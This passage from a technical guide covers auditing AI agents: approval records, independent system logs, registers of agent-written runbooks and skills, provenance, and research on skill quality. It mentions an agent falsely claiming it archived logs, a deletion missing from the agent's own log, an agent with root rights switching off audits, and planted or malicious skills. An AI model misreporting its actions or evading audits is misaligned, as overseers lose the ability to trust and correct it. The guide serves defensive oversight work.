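| The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable for March | A configuration doesn't record any emails |
| Email tx-19: the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient at 10:02:15 | This email complied | Three separately written records agree |
| Email tx-23: someone clicked to confirm in the agent's chat window, but the complete server log has no permission | Claim contradicted | The policy requires a permission |
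| Email tx-31: the agent's log names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | The lost log could have contained the permission |
| A valid signed agent log lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email | A person could have used the agent's account |

Email tx-19 complied, but that doesn't support the claim about March. Even without tx-23, the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a permission to support that claim. The verdict on tx-23 depends just as much on a complete server log. If the server had lost its records for that day, the missing permission would prove nothing. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the agent.

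### A click and a permission for exact arguments

The user who clicked to confirm tx-23 may have wanted the agent to send it. The click is weak evidence of that because it was recorded by the agent's own interface, which is part of the system being audited. An interface can also log a click without recording exactly what the person agreed to, in which case the log wouldn't show whether the recipient or attachment changed between the click and the sending.

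A permission from the authorization server avoids both problems because a separate system writes it and it names the recipient and the attachment. The gateway could compare each email with its permission and refuse any that differ. Zhao cites a September 2026 IETF draft on agent identity, under which local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft has no legal force.

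On db-2, the operator saw the exact command before approving the deletion, but the harness wrote the approval. The command ended in the wildcard pattern `debug.log.*`, and 18 seconds passed before it ran. If reportd had started a new log file in that time, the same command could have deleted a different set of files. Approving the command's text is therefore weaker than approving the files themselves.

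A stricter permission would identify the two files by path, size and modification time, and expire after one use. A small program on db-2 could check the permission and delete only those files. This works only if the agent has no other way to delete them, so the operator would also have to remove the agent's general root rights.

One approval can cover the exact arguments of several actions. Zhao's policy allows one permission to cover several documents for one recipient, and the operator of db-2 could likewise approve a list of 50 old logs at once. Approval doesn't show what the person understood, whether it covers one action or many.

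### Second writers that a team already has

Zhao suggests choosing a second source of records for each type of consequential action and regularly comparing those records with the agent's. Infrastructure teams usually have several sources to choose from. What each one records depends on its settings, and detailed logging is often off by default.

| Second writer | What it can record about db-2 | What it misses |
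| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud audit log | Calls to the cloud provider, such as deleting a disk snapshot or stopping the server | Commands inside the server, and often reads of stored data |
| Operating-system audit | Programs that ran, files that changed, and the login account behind them | Anything its rules don't cover, and the meaning of a database query |
| Database log | Connections and queries, including a command to drop a table | Log files deleted through the shell, and any queries it isn't set to record |
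| Network gateway | Connections to other systems, with times, addresses and amounts of data | Local deletions, traffic by another route, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |

Of these, only the operating-system audit would show that the agent deleted the debug logs. If the agent dropped a database table instead, that audit might show only the database program changing its own files, so the operator would need the database log.

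Specialised tools can add detail. *AgentSight* (2025) observes both an agent's encrypted network traffic and its requests to the operating system, which helps the operator match what the model asked for with what happened. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks an agent's processes and ordinary files from the kernel, the core of the operating system. It is designed for cases where the agent hasn't gained control of the kernel. An agent with root rights, like the one on db-2, might be able to take that control or switch off the audit. The operator should therefore limit what the agent can run as root and send audit records to another machine immediately.

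An outside service can also keep a separate record of an agent's actions. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt for the interaction and publish it in encrypted form for the agent's owner. These receipts wouldn't cover a local command such as `rm`.

A second writer can lose records too. *HANSARD* (2026) numbers the entries on each channel in sequence, so a missing entry leaves a gap. The numbers can't reveal actions on a channel that nobody records.

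An operator can also compare snapshots of the server taken before and after a run. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes such snapshots and doesn't rely on agents' own reports. On db-2, two lists of files would show that an access log was missing even if no system had recorded its deletion. They wouldn't show who deleted it, or any file that the agent created and removed between the snapshots.

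### Six agent entries and seven system entries

The operator can now compare the end of the agent's log with the system records. Suppose the agent's log has six entries, act-0014 to act-0019, and the system records have seven, s1 to s7. The service manager on db-2 wrote s5, and the operating-system audit wrote the rest. The harness's checks run under a separate account and don't appear here.

| Agent's log | System records | Result |
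| --- | --- | --- |
| act-0014: measure the log directory | s1, 14:03:31: svc-agent ran `du` | Match |
| act-0015: list the log directory | s2, 14:04:10: svc-agent ran `ls` | Match |
| act-0016: delete the log directory, blocked | None | As expected |
| act-0017: delete two debug logs | s3, 14:06:10: svc-agent deleted debug.log.1<br>s4, 14:06:11: svc-agent deleted debug.log.2.gz | Match, one entry to two |
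| act-0018: restart reportd | s5, 14:08:05: reportd restarted | Match |
| None | s6, 14:08:40: svc-agent deleted access.log.1 | Unexplained |
| act-0019: save runbook "disk cleanup" | None | No second writer |
| None | s7, 14:10:00: a scheduled job compressed a system log | Unrelated to the agent |

Five of the seven system entries match something in the agent's log. The commands have no correlation identifier, so the operator has to match entries by account, path and time. If the two clocks differ, the operator could pair the wrong entries, especially when the agent runs the same command several times.

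An entry without a match isn't always a problem. The harness blocked act-0016, so the missing system entry is consistent with the block having worked, provided the audit was running and lost nothing at that moment. The harness saved the runbook outside db-2, so these records can't confirm act-0019. The operator would need a log from the system that stores runbooks.

The deletion of access.log.1 (s6) is the most important entry. The agent could have deleted the file through a script that the harness didn't log, or a colleague could have deleted it using the same account. Until the operator finds out which happened, they can't confirm or reject the claim that the agent deleted nothing without approval.

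Linux's audit records include a number for each login session, which could show whether the agent's run caused deletion s6. If s6 has the same session number as the two approved deletions, and only the agent used that session, the agent's run caused it. If a complete approval log also has no approval for that file, the deletion contradicts the claim. If s6 belongs to a colleague's session, it doesn't count against the agent. Giving the agent its own account, and each run its own session, would make future deletions much easier to trace.

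Clearing the agent of s6 wouldn't by itself support the claim. The operator would also have to show that the audit covered every directory the agent could reach and lost no records, and that the agent couldn't switch the audit off.

A team that runs this comparison every night will want to exclude routine jobs such as s7. It should identify them by their account and the process that started them, not by words in the command. *Hearsay* dropped an early exemption based on wording because an attacker could include the exempt words in a command.

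The team should also check that its matching rules aren't too loose. *Hearsay* compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of an unrelated task, and its program flagged every one. The operator of db-2 can run the same check by comparing today's agent log with last week's system records, which should produce a long list of mismatches.

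## Keeping a register of what the agent has learned

The last entry in the agent's log for db-2 is act-0019, in which the agent saved the runbook "disk cleanup". The runbook now needs its own entry in the artefact register, as does everything else the agent has created and kept.

### Seven kinds of artefact

Agents keep several kinds of artefact, which affect later runs in different ways. For an agent that cleans up servers, they could include:

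| Artefact | Example | Effect on a later run | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact in memory | "reportd keeps its debug logs in /var/log/reportd" | The model reads it along with the request | reportd has moved its logs |
| Summary of a past run | "Archived and deleted old debug logs on 5 October" | It stands in for the full record | It repeats the agent's false claim about the archive |
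| Runbook | "disk cleanup" | The model follows its steps | A step no longer suits the server |
| Skill | A folder with the runbook and a script | The model loads it when a request seems to match its description | The description is too broad |
| Script | `cleanup.sh` | One tool call runs many commands | The agent runs it without reading it |
| Rule | "Debug logs never need a backup" | It applies to every cleanup | Someone needs a particular log |
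| Scheduled job | Run `cleanup.sh` every Sunday at 03:00 | It runs without a request or a model | It keeps deleting files long after the task is over |

A list of "memories" would probably omit permissions, credentials and the conditions that make an agent act unprompted. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, includes these under the broader term "persistent state". Scheduled jobs need particular care because they run without the harness, so it writes no action record for them.

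### Why a procedure needs stricter handling than a fact

An agent can weigh a stored fact against other information. If it remembers that the debug logs are in one directory and a disk listing shows them in another, it can correct itself. But a stored procedure tells the agent what to do, so a wrong step can delete files before anything contradicts it. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that the more directly a stored item leads to action, the stronger its authorisation, provenance and means of recovery should be. They find that current systems rarely make this distinction, and that the same software stores and retrieves both advisory notes and procedures with side effects.

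An agent may also turn a lesson from a single run into a lasting procedure that nobody has tested. Procedures are also a target for attackers. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which malicious instructions in skill files succeeded up to 80% of the time against leading models.

An artefact labelled "fact" can still lead an agent to do harm. For example, an agent that remembers "nobody uses /srv/scratch" could delete another team's backups. The operator should therefore decide how strictly to treat an artefact based on the most harmful action it could lead to.

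### Learning that leaves no text to read

A register of files can't show what an agent has learned through changes to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Ding and colleagues describe two experimental systems that learn this way. TMEM updates a small set of extra weights while the agent is working. PEAM takes skills that the agent used to look up in memory and stores them in extra weights too. The agent then no longer needs the text of those skills in its prompt, which saves time and money.

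However, nobody can open the weights and find an instruction such as "delete debug logs first". Nobody can reliably remove that lesson or trace it to the run it came from, either. The register can still list the whole weights file as one artefact, with its version and the runs that supplied its training data. If the agent learns something harmful, the operator can restore an earlier copy, but this also discards everything else the agent has learned since that copy was made. When a provider hosts the model, the operator may have only a version name to record.

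### The parts of a skill

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on agent skills, define a skill as

S = (C, π, T, R)

- **C, the conditions of use,** determine whether the skill suits the agent's situation and goal. For "disk cleanup", the condition could be a disk more than 90% full.
- **π, the policy,** determines the next action from what the agent has seen and done so far. It can consist of written instructions, code, a trained model or a mixture, and it can call other skills.
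- **T, the termination condition,** determines when to stop, whether or not the skill has worked. The cleanup could stop when the disk is below 75% or when a step fails.
- **R, the interface,** gives the skill a name, inputs and outputs, so that an agent or another program can call it. Here the input could be a server name and the output its disk usage.

The first three parts closely resemble "options", a term for reusable behaviours in reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues add the interface because agents call skills by name. A skill differs from a tool, which performs a single operation, from a plan, which usually serves one run, and from a memory of past events, which doesn't contain a way to act.

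The definition also works as a checklist. The runbook the agent saved on db-2 has a policy but no conditions of use, so another agent could start deleting logs on a disk that is only half full. It also has no instruction to stop if the restart fails.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is the standard early example of an agent that builds its own skill library. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, one part of the system proposes increasingly difficult tasks, and the agent writes a JavaScript function to complete each one. If the function works in the game, Voyager stores it with a plain-language description. For a new task, it searches for skills with similar descriptions. Voyager can test each function quickly in the game, and failed attempts do no lasting damage, but neither is true on a production database server.

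Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses now load skills from folders in a common format:

```
disk-cleanup/
  SKILL.md              name, description and instructions
  scripts/cleanup.sh    optional files
```

The harness first shows the model only the name and description of each skill. The model reads a skill's instructions only if the skill seems to fit the task, so a large library takes up little of the prompt. According to Chalef and colleagues, Anthropic published this format as an open standard in December 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026.

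This way of loading skills depends on accurate descriptions. Jiang and colleagues warn that a poor one can make the agent pick the wrong skill or overlook the right one. The written instructions and the code can also conflict. For example, `SKILL.md` might limit the cleanup to logs older than 30 days while `cleanup.sh` deletes every log. The register should therefore include the text of every file in the folder.

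### The entry for "disk cleanup"

The format covers how to package and load a skill, but not how to verify, version or approve one. A register entry adds those details:

| Field | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier and kind | A permanent number, and whether the artefact is a fact, runbook, script and so on |
| Full text | Everything the agent can read or run, including the stated scope |
| Author | The agent or person who wrote this version, and the person they were working for |
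| Origin and evidence | The run that produced the artefact, and the actions that support each step |
| Version and difference | A number, a hash of the text and the exact changes from the previous version |
| Permissions needed | The access that the steps require |
| Status | Draft, approved, suspended or retired |
| Last use and results | The run, the target, the version and what a check found afterwards |

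Agents may load a draft artefact only in tests. Once it is approved, they may load it in normal runs. Suspension blocks an artefact while someone investigates it. Retirement blocks it permanently, but its entry stays in the register so that people can still understand old action records.

Suppose that a week after the run on db-2, before the team required approval for runbooks, the agent used "disk cleanup" on another server, db-3, and saved a new version. The entry could look like this:

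```
identifier     art-0007
kind           runbook, "disk cleanup"
version        2, saved 2026-10-12 in run-0431; hash 5be9
author         ops-agent 2.3, working for j.ortiz
full text      Applies to: any database server
               1. Find the largest directories with du.
               2. Delete the old debug logs:
                  rm -v -- /var/log/reportd/debug.log.*
               3. Restart reportd to free the space.
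               4. If the disk is still over 75% full,
                  empty /srv/scratch.
origin         version 1: run-0412 on db-2, act-0019
evidence       step 1: act-0014, listed directory sizes
               step 2: act-0017, both files gone
               step 3: act-0018, disk fell to 71%
               step 4: none
difference     - Applies to: db-2
               + Applies to: any database server
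permissions    root rights through sudo, to delete files in
               /var/log/reportd and /srv/scratch and to
               restart reportd
status         draft; nobody has approved either version
last use       run-0431 on db-3, 2026-10-12, version 1
result         disk fell from 93% to 68% (harness check);
               step 4 did not run
```

The runbook has worked on two servers, but step 4, which could delete another team's backups, has never run. Both times, disk usage was already below 75% before that step. An operator can see this from the evidence for each step, but not from the results alone.

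The versions differ by only one line, but that line extends the runbook from one server to all of them. Ding and colleagues propose a general rule that no change to a stored item should silently widen its scope. A harness can enforce this by holding any new version that adds targets or permissions until a person approves it.

The same survey models a stored item with eight fields: its content, authority, scope, openness to change, provenance, links to the decisions it affected, kind and time. Most memory systems represent only the content explicitly. Only 27 of the 435 works describe any way to roll back a stored item or its effects, and some of those cover only the item, not its effects.

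### How Zep exposes agent-written skills

Chalef and colleagues at Zep, which sells memory software for agents, describe a service the company offers that writes skills from records of past runs. They decided against storing each skill only as a `SKILL.md` file, because such a file has no links to evidence, version history or results.

| Information | Skill folder alone | Zep's service |
| --- | --- | --- |
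| Evidence | No standard place for it | Links from each field of a skill to events in past runs |
| Versions | Only if the team adds version control | Permanent versions; restoring an old one creates a new version |
| Approval | The format has no rules for it | Automatic by default; a team can require a person's approval |
| Use | No record | A link from the version to the task and its outcome |

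Zep produces two views of each skill, one with the evidence for reviewers and one with only the instructions, which the agent receives by default. Only a success confirmed by a tool, an authorised person or another outside system can support a new skill, so the agent's own report is not enough. Under these rules, step 4 of "disk cleanup" shouldn't be accepted, because no event supports it. Deleting a run's record immediately makes every skill that cites it unavailable.

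The service also gives each skill a trust value, which is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. For a skill that has never failed, the formula simplifies to

trust value = t ÷ (t + 3.84)

where t is the number of uses with an independently confirmed outcome. With one such use, "disk cleanup" would have a trust value of about 0.21. It would need 35 successes in a row to reach 0.9. The value treats every success alike, though, so even 35 cleanups that never reached step 4 would reveal nothing about that step.

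Approval is automatic by default so that a new skill can help on the next run. That seems too permissive for an agent that deletes files, but a team can require a person to approve every skill that uses selected tools. Chalef and colleagues tested whether skills helped agents pass more tasks, but not whether reviewers could use the evidence and version history to find a harmful step.

### Artefacts outside the expected folder

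An agent with a shell can save a script anywhere its account can write. The harness may log the command that created the file without recognising the result as something the agent will use again. To find such artefacts, the operator can compare the server with the register:

1. Before the agent's first run, list the files, scheduled jobs and startup settings on the server, with a hash of each.
2. After each run, make the same list again and pick out everything new or changed.
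3. Compare those items with the register, by location and by hash.
4. For each item without an entry, find the run that created it. Then register it, remove it or mark it as ordinary output.

On Linux, these commands cover the most common places:

```
find / -xdev -type f -newerct "2026-10-12 09:00"
crontab -l -u svc-agent
systemctl list-timers --all
atq
```

The first command finds files that have changed since the run began, and the others list scheduled jobs. The search includes files that don't belong to svc-agent, because a file created through `sudo` normally belongs to root. It uses the time each file's status last changed, because a program can easily backdate the modification time. The option `-xdev` keeps the search on one disk, so the operator has to repeat it for any others.

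| Result of the comparison | What it may mean | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same location and hash | Nothing has changed | None |
| Same location, different hash | Someone edited the artefact without saving a new version | Suspend it and compare the texts |
| On the server but not in the register | A new artefact, or just the output of a task | Find the run that created it |
| In the register but not on the server | Someone moved or deleted it | Look for jobs that still call it |

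On db-3, the comparison might reveal a job that runs `/home/svc-agent/cleanup.sh` every Sunday. Suspending "disk cleanup" in the register wouldn't stop it, so the job needs its own entry, linked to the runbook.

Most new files on a server are logs and temporary data, so the register should include only files that an agent or a program will later load, run or follow. Comparing snapshots misses files created and deleted between them. It also misses memories stored in a vendor's cloud service, which the operator needs to export separately.

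### Recognising a reworked copy

A file with an unfamiliar hash could still be an altered copy of a registered skill. The operator needs to know, because any dangerous step will be in the copy too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillTrace*, describe a program that compares skills in three ways:

- **Expression** compares the words in descriptions, instructions and examples.
- **Implementation** compares code, commands and calls to other services.
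- **Operation** compares what starts the skill, the order of its steps and the tools and files it uses. A model extracts this structure once for each skill, and the comparisons themselves need no model.

For expression and implementation, the score is the number of distinct terms two skills share, divided by the number that appear in either. SkillTrace flags the pair if any of its three scores reaches the threshold for that score. Each threshold is set so that its comparison alone flags 5% of independently written skills with the same purpose.

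Suppose someone rewrites "disk cleanup" in new words and a different programming language:

| Comparison | Score (invented) | Threshold | Score ÷ threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expression | 0.10 | 0.172 | 0.58 |
| Implementation | 0.08 | 0.139 | 0.58 |
| Operation | 0.62 | 0.406 | 1.53 |

SkillTrace would flag the copy because it still performs the same steps in the same order. If the program averaged the three results, it would get 0.90 and miss the copy.

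Chen and colleagues tested the program on 820 pairs in which one skill derived from the other, and on 751 pairs of unrelated skills:

| Pair | Flagged by shared words in the whole package | Flagged by SkillTrace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New name and description | 100% | 100% |
| Complete rewrite by a model | 32% | 78% |
| Code kept, text rewritten | 92% | 100% |
| Text kept, code replaced | 74% | 98% |
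| Independent skills with the same purpose | 5% | 10% |

The program finds extra matches but also more false ones, because any one of the three comparisons can flag a pair. If a company had 30 independently written cleanup skills, comparing a new one with each would produce about three false matches. Many of the derived pairs were rewrites that the researchers generated with models, and none were designed to evade this particular program.

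In a separate search of 36,446 public skills, 49 of the 50 most popular had at least one likely copy. For the full collection, Chen and colleagues left out the comparison of operations, because unrelated skills often follow the same generic steps. They regard a match as a reason for a person to check for copying, not as proof of it, because two skills can share a template.

### Links in both directions

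If the developer finds logs missing on db-3, the operator has to trace the deletion to the runbook behind it, so each action record must list the artefacts in the agent's prompt at the time, with their versions. If someone discovers a fault in the runbook, the operator has to find every action the agent took by following it, so the register must let the operator look up every run that loaded a given version.

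The World Wide Web Consortium published a general model for such links, PROV, in 2013, and Wang and colleagues drew on it for their survey of agents' evidence. PROV describes provenance with entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as one version of a runbook. An activity happens over time, such as a run. An "agent" in PROV is any person, organisation or program that bears responsibility, so j.ortiz counts as one too. For "disk cleanup", the links would be:

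```
runbook v1   wasGeneratedBy      run-0412
run-0431     used                runbook v1
runbook v2   wasGeneratedBy      run-0431
runbook v2   wasDerivedFrom      runbook v1
run-0431     wasAssociatedWith   ops-agent
ops-agent    actedOnBehalfOf     j.ortiz
```

An operator who finds a fault in version 1 can follow the second line to the deletions on db-3, and the fourth to version 2, which probably has the same fault. If the links pointed only to the name "disk cleanup", they wouldn't show which version the agent had read.

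Summaries and merged notes need these links too. Ding and colleagues find that systems often drop the sources when they condense several records into one. If a summary of ten cleanups contains a false claim but lists no sources, the operator can't tell which run introduced the claim.

### Loaded, but did it matter?

The word "used" in the PROV example is too strong, because the harness can record that it put version 1 into the prompt, but not whether the model used it. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 runs of coding agents with three memory systems. Most of the memories that reached the agents were irrelevant to the task. Of the relevant ones, between 51% and 80% went unused, depending on the system.

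An action may also match a memory without having been influenced by it. The agent on db-3 might have restarted reportd because of the runbook, or because a list of open files had already shown the need. Xu and colleagues therefore compare each memory with everything else the agent could see at the time, and check whether it had already planned the action. They also record which text the agent received, since a search result may show only the first lines of a note. On db-3, a preview that ended before step 4 couldn't have caused the agent to empty /srv/scratch. A model makes these judgements from the record of the run, so they are estimates.

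Collecting more logs doesn't necessarily help. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if a system always retrieves the same number of memories, its record of retrievals and outcomes can never determine what any one of them contributed. Suppose that the agent always loads two artefacts, and that its chance of success is a baseline plus the contribution of each. Two different explanations fit the same log:

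| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Contribution of the runbook | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Contribution of every other artefact | 0 | 0.10 |
| Runbook plus one other | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two others | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Runbook alone | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The other artefacts are useless in explanation A and helpful in explanation B, but runs with exactly two artefacts can't distinguish the two explanations. If every run loads k artefacts, adding s to every contribution and subtracting k × s from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged. Runs that load a different number can distinguish the explanations, as the last row shows. On one set of questions, varying the number and including rarely retrieved memories raised the share of memories with a measurable contribution from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Varying the number still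 can't separate the contributions of two artefacts that the agent always loads together.

A more direct test is to repeat the task with and without the artefact. *ConMem* (2026) does this for single memories, keeping the model's settings the same, and assesses whether the memory changed the answer separately from whether the answer was good. The operator could run ten cleanups with the "disk cleanup" runbook and ten without it, each on a fresh copy of db-3. One pair wouldn't be enough, because an agent's path varies from run to run. If the agent empties /srv/scratch in nine of the runs with the runbook and one of the runs without it, the runbook very probably caused the difference.

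Until someone has run such a test, the register should label the link between run-0431 and the runbook as "loaded", or as "consistent with" if the commands also match the runbook's steps. Only a controlled comparison justifies "influenced", and even that shows how the agent tends to behave, not what caused a particular deletion.

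## Testing, reviewing and retiring learned knowledge

An agent doesn't necessarily improve as its register grows. Of 60 saved runbooks, ten could be near-copies of each other, twenty could describe servers that no longer exist, and one could delete backups. Even correct artefacts make the agent's task harder, because it has to pick the right one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) gave agents human-written skills for 84 tasks in three ways: with an instruction to load them, with a free choice of whether to load them, and mixed with distracting skills from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially across the three settings, although the right skills were available in all of them.

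The quality of skills also varies widely. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, some of them probably duplicates. The average quality score was 6.2 out of 12.

### Human-written skills, agent-written skills and none

SkillsBench is a benchmark of 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software engineering. A program, rather than a person or model, checks each result. Li and colleagues ran every task three times with human-written skills and three times without, on 18 combinations of model and harness. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The skills hurt performance on 13 tasks, for example by prescribing an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked.

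On three of the combinations, the researchers also tested skills that the agent had written for itself:

| Harness and model | No skills | Agent-written | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. However, this experiment doesn't test learning from experience. In one session, the agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. In a new session, the agent then attempted the task with those skills. The agent that wrote the skills hadn't seen any of the steps work, whereas the agent on db-2 had at least finished a cleanup before it saved its runbook.

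The 11-point fall in the pass rate also has several causes. Li and colleagues read the records of selected runs with extreme results. In 10 of the 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills. In one Claude Code run, the agent spent the whole attempt writing the skill. Unused skills should leave the pass rate roughly unchanged, so these records don't fully explain the fall.

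The case study by Jiang and colleagues reports a smaller loss. Across 86 tasks, seven combinations and 7,308 runs, human-written skills raised scores by 16.2 points, while agent-written skills lowered them by 1.3. The effect of agent-written skills ranged from a gain of 1.4 points with Claude Opus 4.6 to a loss of 5.6 with GPT-5.2 in Codex. These figures come from an earlier version of SkillsBench, so they don't independently confirm the later ones. Jiang and colleagues call for replication on other benchmarks.

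### Why some later results are better

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, obtained agent-written skills that beat the human-written ones. They used 83 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna in Codex:

| Skills | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% |
| Agent-written before the task, untested | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Agent-written and revised with Skill∞ | 60.7% |

In Skill∞, an agent tries a draft skill on a task, studies the record of what failed and proposes up to four revisions in total. A separate reviewer, which can't see the first agent's reasoning, rejects any revision that makes no substantive change, that agents never load, or that is unusable as written. The method also improves its own instructions for revising skills, and without that step the pass rate was 55.9%.

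Two other papers report results between these. In *SkillAxe* (2026), one round of revision based on an evaluation closed 47% to 67% of the gap between model-written and human-written skills. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agents did better on the SkillLearnBench benchmark with their own skills than with none, but worse than with human-written ones.

The main difference seems to be whether something outside the model tested the skill before the agent relied on it. Extra computing probably also helped, since Skill∞ used an average of 8.7 million input tokens to improve each skill. Human-written skills stayed ahead in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Tao and colleagues note that their method needs a program that can score results reliably. On db-2, a program can measure free disk space, but it can't easily determine whether anyone needed the deleted logs.

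### Thirty rewrites without a test

Agents also rewrite skills to shorten them, update them or adapt them to another model. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in human-written skills and improve them, thirty times in a row, without running anything. Each model then used its own rewritten skills.

On SkillsBench, the average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty, and all six models did worse. On a set of medical calculations, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved with no skill.

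To find out what the skills had lost, the researchers asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the original. They then split the original into items, such as steps and commands, and checked which ones survived. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's versions remained, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the lost items that appeared in none of the ten versions recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items.

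Almost any model would write "check which directories are largest" in the "disk cleanup" runbook. A model would be less likely to know that reportd keeps deleted logs open, so a rewrite would probably drop that line first. Thirty untested rewrites are an extreme case, but the loss after a single rewrite is a good reason to test every new version.

Guo and colleagues also left the original text unchanged, marked the items that the model wouldn't have written itself, and added a note asking the agent to follow them. This raised the pass rate by 4.8 points. An operator could use the same comparison to find the lines that need the most careful review.

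### One lucky run, or a system that has changed

A procedure can work once because of circumstances the agent didn't notice. On db-2, restarting reportd freed the space because reportd had the deleted file open. On another server, the database itself could have the deleted file open, and restarting reportd would interrupt reportd's users without freeing any space.

An experiment by Chalef and colleagues suggests how narrow such lessons can be. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated applications in which each scenario has three variants. Skills raised the pass rate by 5.9 to 22.2 points on the variants whose successful runs the skills cited. On the other variants of the same scenarios, the pass rate changed by between −1.4 and +2.1 points, apart from one result of +9.0.

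A procedure can also be right when the agent saves it and wrong six months later. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can override fresh evidence because nothing marks it as expired. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites SWE-Skills-Bench, a test of skills in software projects, where skills brought limited gains and made some tasks go worse because they conflicted with the project. This is evidence of a mismatch between skill and project, but measuring ageing would require running the same skill before and after a change to the system.

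### Contradictions, lost checks and planted text

Merging similar notes can remove an important difference between them. In one AppWorld scenario, some variants needed songs that the user had "liked and downloaded", and others needed songs "liked or downloaded". Zep's software kept one rule, and skills lowered the results on that scenario for two of the nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. On a server, an agent might similarly merge separate notes on how long to keep debug logs and access logs into "delete logs after seven days".

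Agents may also leave out a safeguard because the task succeeds without it. In SkillsBench, a human-written skill for reading vital signs from radar data included a cross-check of the result. The agent's own version omitted the check, and its limits were too loose to flag an implausible answer. This is a single case. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that rewriting could remove local safeguards too, since a model wouldn't usually write them on its own. However, Guo and colleagues didn't count safeguards separately.

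Text from an outsider can enter an agent's memory through a web page, a support ticket or a downloaded skill. Chalef and colleagues cite research in which someone with no access to the memory store used only ordinary queries to make an agent save harmful entries. The agent may not act on such an entry until much later, when the original message is no longer in view.

Estimates of how many public skills are malicious vary widely. One study that Chalef and colleagues cite found 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Jiang and colleagues describe a marketplace, ClawHub, where the share peaked at 36.8% and nearly 1,200 malicious skills stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency. ClawHub initially had no automated scanning or proof of who had published a skill. Jiang and colleagues add that ordinary virus scanners look for malicious programs and can miss harmful instructions written in plain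 language.

### A review procedure for "disk cleanup"

Tao and colleagues recommend that people review what a skill does before deploying it, because an agent may load it without asking. The review of the runbook on db-3 could have five parts.

**Trial runs.** Running the cleanup with and without the runbook on fresh copies of the server shows whether the runbook influences the agent, and can also show whether it helps. The copies should differ from the server as it was in the run that produced the runbook. In one copy, another process holds the deleted log open. In another, deleting logs doesn't free enough space and /srv/scratch contains backups, so the agent reaches step 4, which has never run. Each trial needs separate scores for the result and for harm, because otherwise a run that frees disk space by deleting backups would count as a success.

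**Approval according to permissions.** The most harmful action an artefact could lead to can also decide who approves it and for how long. The periods here are starting points, not research findings:

| Most harmful action it could lead to | Approval | Expires after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | Automatic, if the tests pass | 180 days |
| Reversible change | The operator | 90 days |
| Irreversible change | The operator and the owner of the data | 30 days |

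**Expiry.** An expired artefact goes back to draft until it passes its tests. A change to the system should also end the approval early. For "disk cleanup", such changes include a new version of reportd, a different log directory, or another team starting to use /srv/scratch. The register therefore has to list what each artefact depends on.

One failure is enough to suspend an artefact automatically if the agent touched the wrong files or a safeguard blocked it. For ordinary failures, the harness could suspend an artefact after two failures in ten uses. An artefact with a true failure rate of 30% has about an 85% chance of triggering this rule in ten uses. One with a rate of only 5% still has about a 9% chance, so a person should review each suspension before retiring anything.

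An operator who restores an earlier version of a runbook has to test it against the current system. Going back to version 1 of "disk cleanup" would limit the runbook to db-2 again, but both versions contain the dangerous step 4, so the operator needs a version 3 without it. Restoring a version also doesn't bring back deleted files.

### How Zep builds skills from verified runs

Zep's service automates much of the review but leaves out the trial runs. Chalef and colleagues describe how it turns the record of a run into a skill:

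1. The harness sends in the record and its outcome. Zep judges how well confirmed the outcome is by the identity of whoever submitted the confirmation.
2. A model summarises the run, and ordinary software removes any statement that it can't match to a recorded event.
3. A model in the role of "Reflector" proposes a change: add a skill, edit part of one, merge several, report a conflict or do nothing. Small edits leave the rest of the skill alone, since full rewrites can lose details.
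4. Scanners look for private data and for instructions that came from a tool's output.
5. A model in the role of "Curator" checks each claim against the events and the existing skills. If it records a conflict, the affected skill disappears from search until someone resolves it.
6. After any approval that the customer requires, Zep makes all the related changes together or none of them.

A failed run can be used as evidence for a warning in a skill, but not for a step. A failure followed by a successful retry counts as one piece of evidence, not two.

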